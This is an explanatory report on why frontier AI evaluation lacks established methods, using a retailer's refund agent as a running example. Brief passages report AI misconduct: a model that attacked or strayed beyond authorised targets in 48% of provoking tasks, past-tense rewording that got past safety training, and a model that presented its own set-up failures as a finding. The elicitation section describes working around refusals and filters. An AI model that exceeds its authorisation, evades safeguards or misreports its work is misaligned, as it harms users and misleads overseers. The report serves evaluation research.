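# Why evaluating frontier AI systems lacks established methods, and what that means for assurance

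## What evaluation, assurance and certification are, and what an established method provides

Evaluating frontier AI systems means testing products built on the most capable general-purpose AI models to learn what those products can do and how they tend to behave. Developers, governments, customers and independent laboratories run these tests and use the results to decide whether to release a model, buy a product or restrict its use. Assurance gives people who did not run the tests justified confidence in a stated claim about the system. In older branches of engineering, that confidence comes from established methods, where the tester knows how large the error is and a second laboratory can repeat the work and get the same result. Frontier AI has many tests but no agreed method of this kind.

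### From model to certificate

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. An AI agent is a system that uses tools and takes actions towards a goal with little or no human involvement. When a customer writes in, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the case against the refund policy, and either sends the money or declines the request.

The agent contains a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation, and a system as one or more models combined with other components for practical use. Here the model is the trained network alone, which its developer may sell to thousands of other firms. The system is that network plus the retailer's instructions, the payment tool, the filters and the settings. Testing the model cannot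 replace testing the system. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports safety scores that differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and concludes that tests of the bare model misrepresent the safety of models that will work as agents.

An evaluation is a structured test that produces evidence about what a model or system can do or tends to do. If the retailer's engineers write 500 invented refund requests, run the agent on them and count the wrong payments, they have evaluated the system. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The 500 requests would become a benchmark if the engineers published them with a scoring rule and ran six competing models on them. Other evaluations have no fixed tasks. In red teaming, specialists try to make the system misbehave in any way they can find, and in an uplift study,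 researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the AI.

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word assurance to accountancy and describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, a process or an organisation. Assurance differs from testing because it includes communicating the evidence to people who did not gather it. The retailer's finance director and its insurer never saw the 500 requests, and they want to know whether they can rely on a sentence such as "the agent rarely pays out when it should not". They can do so only if everyone means the same thing by "rarely" and trusts the same way of finding out, which is why the guide says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

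Certification makes the communication formal. The vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000:2020, an international standard whose definitions appear in the glossary of Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project. Gaia-X's *Attestation* defines an attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that a product or body has met specified requirements. A company that makes this statement about its own product issues a declaration. Gaia-X's *Certification* defines certification as attestation by a third party. Gaia-X's *Accreditation* describes accreditation as a third party's formal demonstration that a testing or certifying body is competent, impartial and consistent. BSI, the British standards body, groups all of these with testing and inspection under the name conformity assessment.

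So the accreditor vouches for the certifier, the certifier vouches that the agent meets a standard, and the standard relies on a test. If someone repeated the test next week and got a different result, the certificate would still have been properly issued, but the insurer would learn very little from it. A certificate is also not a legal guarantee, because under a note to the ISO definition, an attestation does not by itself create a contractual or legal guarantee.

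### Five marks of an established method

For shop scales, the bottom of that chain is solid. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) sets out the requirements and tests for these scales in the 2006 edition of its recommendation R 76-1. These requirements and tests have the five features that identify an established test method.

| Mark | What it means | The shop scale |
|---|---|---|
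| A defined quantity | Everyone agrees what the number measures | Mass, in grams or kilograms |
| A written procedure | Another tester can follow the same steps | Set tests, such as moving a load of about a third of capacity to different positions on the pan |
| A known error | The tester knows how far off the measurement may be | Test weights with an error of at most a third of what the scale is allowed |
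| Agreement between laboratories | Competent testers get the same result, within stated limits | Weights that answer to a common standard, and a common report form so that authorities can accept each other's results |
| An accepted pass criterion | The limit exists before the test starts | A maximum permissible error for every load |

Suppose a tester puts a 1.5 kg test weight on a medium-accuracy scale that takes loads up to 15 kg and has steps of 1 g in its lowest range. The permitted error at that load is 1 g either way, and the test weight itself may be off by no more than a third of that. Ignoring rounding, the first weighing is 0.8 g too high and the second is 0.6 g too low, so each result is within the limit. But the two differ by 1.4 g, and OIML allows repeated weighings of one load to differ by no more than the permitted error. The scale therefore fails, although it would have passed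 on either weighing alone.

The rules also limit where the result applies. This scale has a minimum load of 20 g, at which the permitted error of half a gram is already 2.5% of the load, compared with less than 0.1% at 1.5 kg. Once the scale is in service, its permitted error doubles, presumably to allow for wear.

No method starts out with all five marks. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, recall that early thermometers gave divergent readings, which led their makers to look for a reliable liquid, and that calibrating them changed how people understood temperature. Car safety developed similarly. Attention went first to drivers' mistakes, then to the car's crashworthiness, which in Europe later came to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. That AI evaluation is young does not mean it cannot mature. But those fields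 had time to study a fairly stable object. OIML's requirements specify performance rather than design, so one set of rules covers both mechanical and electronic scales. By contrast, Weidinger and colleagues describe a field that produces AI benchmarks quickly and expects them to lose much of their usefulness within a few months.

### Why frontier models fit this pattern badly

Unlike a scale, which has one purpose, generative AI is deliberately open-ended, and Weidinger and colleagues see this as the source of vague measurement targets such as "general intelligence". Narrower targets can be vague too. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Steed and Bergman observe that many evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured. For example, a developer may claim that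 a model can reason mathematically based on its score for answering maths problems, although the two are different. They add that some reports omit error bars.

The output also varies from run to run. Most models choose their words with an element of chance, so the same refund request can get two different answers. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on profiling models for particular applications, reports two identical runs over 20 cases whose accuracy differed by 0.056. Evaluators often have a second AI model mark the answers, and the paper's grader changed its verdict on 16.2% of the items it marked more than once, even at the setting that should make its output most repeatable. This is more troubling because the grader plays the role of the test weight in the shop scale example, and a laboratory would not release a test weight that varied this much.

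A test result for an AI system can go out of date in ways that a result for a shop scale does not. One reason is that the system keeps changing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a study by a British research institute, warns that small changes to an application, including further training by a customer, can alter its behaviour unpredictably and even override built-in safety features. Even if the system stays the same, a result can go out of date when outsiders discover better ways to draw out the model's abilities. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, lists such discoveries among the occasions for a new test.

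This would matter less if a theory predicted how a system behaves between tested cases. An inspector checks a scale at a handful of loads and trusts it in between, because the physics of weighing gives little reason to expect that a scale that is right at 1 kg and 2 kg will be badly wrong at 1.4 kg. No comparable theory links an AI system's results on the 500 invented refund requests to its behaviour on the 501st. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasts this with aerospace and medicine, where strong theory helps to show that a safety test holds generally.

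### How the concern took shape

In early 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, called for a "science of evals". It compared the field to early aviation, when pioneers were still trying to get aircraft to fly reliably, and argued that evaluations needed formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence before anyone based high-stakes decisions on their results.

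In July of that year the Ada Lovelace Institute reported that there was no agreed terminology or set of methods for evaluation. People disagreed even about what the word "evaluation" meant. Some used it for tests of a model's outputs, while others included studies of the model's effects on users and society. The institute had reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts from developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society, a small sample but enough to show that specialists disagree about their terms. It thought evaluations were most usable for exploring risks, less so for investigating a particular model or company, and least ready to serve as a compulsory test before sale.

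The UK AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) came to a similar view. It had built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world and tested several models before their release, but in 2024 it still considered the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. It thought they could provide a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses, and a check on companies' claims by someone without the companies' conflicts of interest. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is more credible because the institute had good reason to think well of its own tests.

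Later work has mostly added reasons for this conclusion rather than changed it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) found that current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likened the field to a "wild-west" of practices whose results nobody can compare. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) described technical standards for AI systems and their assurance as still developing. Guidance has since begun to appear, including the preliminary consensus on automated evaluations in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

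Bengio and colleagues call the central problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. Their assessment drew on an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They give three reasons for the gap.

- Many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they name. Multiple-choice questions, for instance, can let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut.
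- Benchmark scores are a poor guide to behaviour with real users. In one study, researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed similar.
- Nobody can foresee every way of failing. Rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past some models' safety training.

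The study of warmer models is the most telling of these, because the models' behaviour changed a good deal but their benchmark scores barely did. The assessment covers evidence published before December 2025, and developers may have closed particular loopholes since. Its larger point about method is that computer scientists cannot yet offer "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, whereas mature safety-critical industries often hold their systems to quantified reliability thresholds.

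### Two claims about the refund agent

Suppose the retailer's insurer wants assurance that the agent makes very few unauthorised payments, meaning payments that the refund policy does not allow. The insurer also wants assurance that the model inside the agent cannot give a novice serious help with a dangerous task, such as making a biological weapon. This second assurance matters even for a refund agent because anyone can open the chat window, and a determined user may get the agent to act outside its role.

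Bengio and colleagues report that current techniques lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. They also report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards are largely part of the product around the model, so a claim that fails for the model might still hold for the product. The claim about the product would need separate evidence.

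The two claims differ in logical form. The first is about a rate under conditions that the retailer can partly control. The retailer can cap the size of each refund, or let the payment tool act only on orders in its database, much as an airline keeps its aircraft within the temperatures and speeds they were designed for. The engineers can then check each payment against the order record without an AI grader. One can at least imagine a test of this claim that has all five marks.

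The second claim is that no prompt, tool or further training would bring out the dangerous ability. One convincing demonstration refutes it. A failed attempt supports it only to the extent that the attempt was serious, and the AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get nearly as much out of a system as a well-motivated actor could. The retailer cannot limit the scope of this claim, either, since it concerns the model wherever it runs. Even the first mark is missing, because nobody has settled how much help counts as serious, or how little a person must know to count as a novice.

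## Deciding what to measure and setting up the test

The retailer's insurer wants to know that the refund agent makes very few unauthorised payments. Nobody can test this claim yet, because it doesn't define "very few" as a number or say what the payments should be counted against.

### From a claim to a quantity

Suppose the refund policy allows 400 of the engineers' 500 invented requests and rules out the other 100. The agent pays 390 of the 400 and wrongly pays 5 of the 100. The engineers can truthfully tell the insurer that unauthorised payments came to 1% of all requests, about 1.3% of payments, or 5% of the requests the agent should have declined.

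The 5% is the most useful figure, because it does not depend on how many bad requests the engineers invented. If 4% of the retailer's real requests fall outside the policy, and the agent treats them as it treated the invented ones, it will wrongly pay 5% of that 4%, or 0.2% of all requests. If word spreads that the agent is easily persuaded and the share of bad requests rises to 20%, the same agent will wrongly pay 1% of all requests.

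None of these figures shows how often the agent makes the opposite mistake of turning down a legitimate request. An agent that declines everyone makes no unauthorised payments but is useless, so the engineers also need the share of legitimate requests that it turned down, here 10 in 400, or 2.5%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance from nine countries and the European Union for outside testers, gives a similar example for hiring software, where one firm may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about filtering out weak ones.

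The guidance asks evaluators to settle why they are testing before they pick a test, then to define precisely what they are measuring and say what they have left out. For the refund agent, the definition might be "the share of requests outside the written policy on which the agent sends money without an employee's approval". That still doesn't settle whether store credit counts as money, or whether a payment is unauthorised when the policy covers broken goods and a customer lies convincingly about a broken kettle the agent cannot see. The retailer and the insurer should agree on the answers before they see any results, because afterwards each will prefer the answers that suit its own interests.

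The insurer's other claim, that the model cannot give a novice serious help with a dangerous task, is harder to quantify. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes three common approaches in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

- A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer infers that it is no more dangerous. This is cheap, but it does little for a model that is more capable than everything before it.
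- A bottleneck assessment starts from experts' views of where novices get stuck, such as practical laboratory work, and tests whether the model can get them past that point. A reassuring result depends on the experts having picked the right bottleneck.
- In a threat simulation, novices work through a stand-in for a long stretch of the whole process, some with the model and some without. It relies least on guesses about bottlenecks, and it needs far more people and time.

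Suppose 6 of 30 novices finish the simulation without the model and 15 of 30 finish with it. The success rate rises from 20% to 50%, but the tester still has to decide whether a 30-point increase counts as "serious help". Developers set such thresholds in their own safety frameworks, so two developers could reach different verdicts on the same result.

### Capability, tendency, reliability and risk

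A test result can be evidence about an AI system's capability, tendency, reliability or risk, and people often cite a result about one as if it established another. Capability is what the system can do at its best. Tendency is what it does when it has several options. Reliability is how often it does ordinary tasks correctly. Risk is the harm that results in the world, which also depends on many things besides the system.

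If an order is 31 days old and the policy's limit is 30 days, capability is whether the agent can work out that the order is too old. Tendency is whether it pays anyway when the customer pleads, and reliability is whether it gets such orders right day after day. Estimating risk also requires the retailer's own figures. If the agent wrongly paid 5% of out-of-policy requests in the test, and the retailer's records give 100,000 requests a year, with 4% outside the policy and £40 at stake in each, the retailer loses £8,000 a year.

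*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports results about both capability and tendency. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark that measures capability. To test tendency, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond what they were authorised to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked or strayed beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the public product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The 48% figure does not show how often customers saw this behaviour, because OpenAI chose tasks that would provoke it and customers use the model with its safeguards on.

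Confusing capability with reliability or behaviour can lead to serious mistakes in either direction. A retailer that reads a high capability score as reliability will buy an agent that can apply the policy but often doesn't. An insurer that reads good behaviour as a lack of capability may conclude that a model cannot help with a weapon when it has only seen the model refuse.

### Whether a benchmark measures the right thing

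Writing 500 good test cases is slow, so most evaluators first look for an existing benchmark. The main question is whether the benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures what people say it measures. For instance, a customer-service benchmark might score an agent on how satisfied its simulated customers are. An agent that handles refunds could score well by giving customers whatever they asked for, which is what the insurer is worried about.

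The International Network recommends reading the test items by hand where possible and recording whether the benchmark measures the ability directly, measures something related to it, or only predicts an outcome of interest. The last two need separate evidence for the connection, and there is often little of it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI reviewed a batch of eight benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, judged three flawed and found too little information to decide on the other four. The sample is small and Epoch chose it, but if specialists lack the information to judge half of these benchmarks, a retailer's engineers will not be able to judge them either.

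Combining many benchmarks into one score, as Epoch does in its Capabilities Index, does not solve the problem. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software benchmarks alone, however, Fable scored 167 and Astra scored 164. A firm that used the overall score to choose a model for software work would have picked the weaker one for that purpose.

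Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work, where the gap between a benchmark and a job is easiest to see. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help. Epoch marked the work against the standards it applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

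In November, Epoch published results for the next versions of both models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index. This is one organisation's work, and one or two tasks can greatly change the result of a test that has only a handful. Still, a place at the top of the index did not mean that a model could do this work unaided.

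The leaders' 65% in October is also less impressive than it sounds. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if an employee had submitted it. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. Similarly, a refund agent could earn three marks out of four for finding the order, reading the policy correctly and writing a courteous reply, but still send the money to the wrong person.

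Other testers pick different work. GDPx, a benchmark from the commercial newsletter SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, law and cybersecurity. SemiAnalysis left out fields like government and real estate because it expects frontier models to matter less there. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first but call it bad at software engineering. As with Epoch's index, the overall winner would have been a poor choice for a firm that wanted a programmer. Either ranking could help the retailer draw up a shortlist, but refund handling is not among SemiAnalysis's 11 fields or Epoch's five areas, so the retailer can't learn from them how often a model will pay the wrong customer.

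### Difficulty, size and marking

A benchmark that fits the purpose may still be too easy, too hard or too small. If every model scores near zero or near 100 per cent, the evaluator learns little about which is better. A score in the middle can be hard to interpret without a comparison. Ten per cent may be a poor result on one test but higher than most specialists would score on another, so it helps to have skilled people take the test too.

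The number of questions in a test matters more than a table of scores suggests. Suppose one model would get 90% of all possible refund questions right and another 93%. On a test of 100 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4 points, larger than the 3-point gap, so the worse model will quite often score higher. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the engineers would need about 1,350 questions for each model, if the two sets of answers vary independently. The questions also need to be varied, because a thousand questions about late parcels are of little use for judging how the agent handles a stolen credit card.

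Marking answers by machine is cheap and works at any scale, but the International Network warns that it creates pressure to test whatever a machine can score. A retailer might end up measuring whether each reply contains a policy number, because that is easy to check, instead of whether the reply is right. The Network therefore asks evaluators to justify the decision to use automatic marking, and to compare the automatic marks with human ones on a representative sample.

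### Leaked answers

Even a well-made test loses its value if the model has already seen the answers, a problem evaluators call contamination. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks and their solutions are published, so a model may recall an answer without being able to solve the problem. Contamination can happen without cheating, and even without exposure to the exact questions, because practice on questions in the same format can also raise a score.

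One way to check for memorization is to set a new test of the same ability. Epoch did this with Slay the Spire, a nearly decade-old strategy video game that models know a lot about. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. Mantell and Stewart report that it then won 35% at the hardest difficulty of the sequel, which came out in 2026. If its skill had come entirely from memory, it should have done badly at the newer game. The comparison is loose because the sequel's hardest setting is easier, with the best human players winning about 95% of games there, against 85% in the original. Memory could therefore still have modestly raised the model's score in the original game.

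A simpler defence is to keep the questions or the answers private. NIST does this in its AI Technology Evaluation programme by using blind data, which is test material that the developers have not seen. This prevents the most direct form of leakage, because a model cannot have memorised a question that nobody outside the test has read. It also makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test, whether deliberately or not.

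Keeping test questions secret doesn't prevent bad questions, and it makes them harder to find because outside experts cannot read them and point out mistakes. Using the questions can also expose them. When a tester sends them to a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the developer could keep a copy, so the tester needs either a binding promise that it won't or a way to run the model elsewhere. Secrecy also doesn't make the test resemble the job. The retailer can keep its 500 requests secret and still learn nothing about fraud if none of them involves a fraudster.

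### When tests become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in addition to the 100% on ExploitBench. A better model could not score much higher. The last few points are also the least reliable. If the answer key is wrong on 2 of every 100 questions, a perfect model scores about 98, so a model that scores 100 has probably had access to the key.

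High scores are therefore ambiguous. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that if everyone scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. Cisco had just built its own cybersecurity benchmark because it had no better way to measure its new models.

How much saturation matters depends on the claim. High scores are what the insurer wants from the refund agent, at least if the test is fair, because the agent needs to get nearly everything right and it doesn't matter whether six other models do too. Saturation is a problem when testing for dangerous knowledge, because a full score establishes only the minimum the model knows, and the insurer wanted an upper limit.

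When top models score too high on a test to be told apart, the usual remedy is a harder test. In Slay the Spire, top models win more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty, but at the hardest one GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20%, GPT-6 Astra 17% and the other models almost none. Epoch could separate the models again by changing the game's settings, but few abilities have tests that are so easy to make harder.

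The independent evaluator METR has had more difficulty. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To calculate it, METR has people do the tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. In January 2026, METR replaced part of its task collection, accepted that this slightly changed what it was estimating, and said it was working to raise the upper limit of what it can measure (METR, 2026).

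In November METR added tasks that it expects to take people far longer than its original ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR's own report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is the amount of human work that long tasks require. If three skilled people each attempt 50 tasks, and each attempt takes a working week, the tester must pay for 150 weeks of work, or about three years of one person's time. On METR's original plot, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months, so the new tasks may be too easy for the models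 by the time the people finish them.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a problem of construct validity, because human time was supposed to stand in for difficulty.

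The human times are uncertain. For some tasks, everyone who tried failed, so METR had to estimate how long they would take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post with published code, found that an error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 10 hours could be anything from about 4 to 23 hours. The doubling time, which measures the speed of progress, changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's figures are therefore good evidence that models are improving fast, but weaker evidence of exactly what a given model can do, which is usually what someone making a claim about one product needs to show.

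METR has also added tasks that call for judgement, where no computer can check the answer. Newsroom America describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Such tasks are far from saturation, but the score now depends on the scorer's opinion, and another laboratory's staff might have given higher scores.

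In cybersecurity, harder tests are expensive to build. Axios reported in July 2026 that the evaluation company EquiStamp had been asked to build a "hard mode" version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Unpublished flaws are useful because a model cannot have read about them. But EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that to do this responsibly the company would have to buy information about them on the exploit market, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a benchmark of 40 flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran a model on it, and each flaw would stop being useful as a test once information about it spread.

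One frontier developer told Canal not to worry, because its model could find new flaws on the open internet. That would save the purchase price, but the tester couldn't score the model in the usual sense, since nobody would know how many flaws there were to find or how hard they were. If the model found nothing, it might be weak, or the software it searched might be sound.

### Elicitation, step by step

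A test's result also depends on how hard the evaluator tries to get the model to perform well. This effort, called elicitation, covers the prompt, the tools, the computing budget and the reasoning level (a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers). The International Network warns that without elicitation, an evaluation can badly underestimate a model that has an ability but does not show it under default settings.

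Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help a novice with laboratory work, and has 100 harmless questions that stand in for the dangerous ones.

1. The tester runs the model with its ordinary settings. It gets 40 questions right and 20 wrong, refuses 25, and hits the limit of its computing budget on the other 15.
2. The tester reads the answers and sorts the failures. The score is 40%, but only the 20 wrong answers are evidence that the model lacks the skill. The refusals and the unfinished answers could hide up to 40 more correct ones, so the model's ability on these questions lies somewhere between 40% and 80%.
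3. The tester tackles each cause separately. Rewording may get round some of the refusals, and a developer can sometimes supply a version of the model that does not refuse. A larger budget lets the model finish. A calculator or a search tool may rescue some of the wrong answers.
4. After every change, the tester runs the questions again and records what changed, why, and what it did to the score. Suppose the score climbs to 62% and then stops rising.
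5. The tester runs the final set-up on 100 new questions, and the model scores 57%. The missing 5 points may well come from overfitting, which means that the tester had tuned the prompt to the particular questions instead of the skill.

The last step is easy to skip when time is short, and the fourth has no natural end. A score that has stopped rising may mean that the tester has reached the model's limit, or only that the tester has run out of ideas. There is no accepted rule for when to stop, and in practice testers often stop because they run out of time. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model before its release instead of weeks, and that they often share a single connection with capped usage. A report that "we could not get the model to do this" means much less after three days of testing than after three months, so it should always state how many days the testing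 lasted.

The computing budget needs particular care, because too small a budget can produce the same low scores as a weak model. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run an experiment on other models. Hong and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra allowed the models so little text to work with that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If blanks at that rate are spread evenly across the questions and count as wrong, a model that would have got 80% right scores about 62%. Human testers can make the same mistake, and nobody will notice unless the report gives the number of blank answers separately.

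### Opposite set-ups for the two claims

When testing for dangerous help, then, the tester should try as hard as possible to get it from the model, because a determined user might do the same. When testing refunds, the tester should use the agent on the retailer's website, with the retailer's instructions and budget, because the insurer is covering that agent and not the best one anyone could build from the model.

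| Setting | Unauthorised payments | Dangerous help |
|---|---|---|
| What is under test | The whole product, as customers meet it | The model, wherever someone might run it |
| Prompt | The retailer's own instructions, unchanged | The best prompt the tester can find |
| Tools | The real order database and a copy of the payment tool | Anything a capable user could add |
| Filters and refusals | Left on | Removed or worked around where possible |
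| Budget and reasoning level | Whatever the retailer pays for in daily use | Raised until the score stops improving |
| Attempts | One per request, because money leaves on the first | Many, with the best one counting |
| Test cases | A realistic mix of requests, including dishonest ones | The hardest steps in the dangerous task |
| Mistake that flatters the product | Too much help from the tester | Too little effort from the tester |

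The last row is where evaluations most easily go wrong by accident. If engineers raise the reasoning level for the refund test to see the agent at its best, they will report fewer wrong payments than customers will cause. In the dangerous-help test, the mistake is to keep the everyday settings because they seem more realistic, since engineers will then report a safer model than the one a determined user can reach.

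Normal use still takes some care to reproduce. Real customers misspell things, change their story halfway through and attach the wrong photograph, and some try to cheat. Five hundred tidy requests written by engineers will have less of all this, and the model may also identify them as a test. It would be better to start from old customer messages, with the names removed, and keep the dishonest ones.

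If the insurer's second worry is about the chat window on the retailer's site rather than the model in general, the tester should leave the filters on and try as hard as possible to get past them. This tests a different claim from the one in the table, and a good result for the product does not apply to the model in general.

### The same settings for every model, or the best for each

The retailer may want to compare six models before it picks one. A prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse, so using identical settings for all six may not be fair. Suppose that with the retailer's current prompt, model A handles 90% of requests correctly and model B handles 84%. After the engineers tune a prompt for each model, A reaches 91% and B reaches 95%. Both comparisons are accurate, so A is the better model to put into the existing product tomorrow, but B would be better after the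 engineers have tuned its prompt.

Identical settings also favour the model already in use. If the retailer has used model A for a year, its engineers have spent that year adjusting the prompt to suit A, so every new model is tested with a prompt tuned for a different one.

The International Network treats marking separately from set-up, and holds that every model should be marked with the same criteria and the same grader, because otherwise the evaluator is comparing graders. How far to standardise the prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. To compare how dangerous models are, the Frontier Model Forum recommends prompting them consistently and checking whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a refusal. Without that check, a model that refuses half the questions under a shared prompt can look less capable than an older model that answers them.

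Testers can also make conditions "identical" in more than one way. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes. If a tester had stopped both models after 40 minutes, Sol would presumably have scored lower and Astra's lead would have looked wider. An equal time limit favours fast models, while an equal spending limit favours cheap ones and would count against Claude Fable 5.2, which Kan and colleagues call smart but expensive. Giving each model the same number of attempts doesn't account for differences in speed or price.

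A retailer can get most of what it needs by running the comparison twice. In the first round, every model gets the existing prompt and the same spending limit per request. In the second, the engineers spend the same amount of time, say two days, tuning the set-up for each model, then test it on requests they did not use for tuning. If the same model scores best in both rounds, the choice is easy. If not, the retailer has to decide whether the better score after tuning is worth the engineers' time. Two days of tuning will probably improve results more with a model the engineers already know than with an unfamiliar one.

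## Measuring inconsistent performance

Suppose the retailer has chosen a model and reruns its 500 test requests a week later with the same prompt and settings. The score will probably change, and the agent will fail some requests it handled correctly the first time. The engineers cannot say how often the agent makes unauthorised payments until they know how much its results vary and why.

### Why the same request gets different answers

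A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "approve" has a probability of 80% and "decline" 20% for a borderline request, about one in five customers who make that request will be refused.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero, the software always takes the most probable one. Messing (2026) warns in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. A model that gives "approve" a 55% probability and "decline" 45% will approve every time, and the engineers will think the case was clear.

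Results can vary even at temperature zero, because computers round as they add, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A provider's servers handle many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order. This hardly matters unless two tokens are almost tied, but then it can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which such differences made accuracy vary, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

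Customers also ask for the same thing in different words. Among the results Messing collects, Sclar and colleagues (2024) found a 76-point spread in accuracy from formatting choices alone, and Alzahrani and colleagues (2024) found that reordering the answer choices moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard. Messing's own test found much less variation, with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, staying between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings. The extreme figures show how much the worst format can hurt a model's results, and engineers can't tell whether their own prompt is bad until they try others.

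The agent's environment also changes. The order database may switch its date format from "2025-01-15" to "Jan 15, 2025", or it may fail to respond. An agent that treats a failed search as proof that the order does not exist will refuse a refund to a customer who deserves one.

Finally, the grader makes mistakes. Messing had three AI judges rate 141 answers from four models on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges, including their disagreements over particular answers and their reactions to different wordings, accounted for 73% of the variance in the overall score. Most of the answers were plainly safe, so the judges disagreed mainly on the 6% that were borderline.

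*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found instead that most of the noise came from the model under test. One likely reason is that Kaplan measured how much a model had changed, using the same judge before and after, so if the judge is too strict both times, the error largely cancels. An insurer who wants to know the actual rate of wrong payments would still have that error in the result.

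### Two agents that both score 70%

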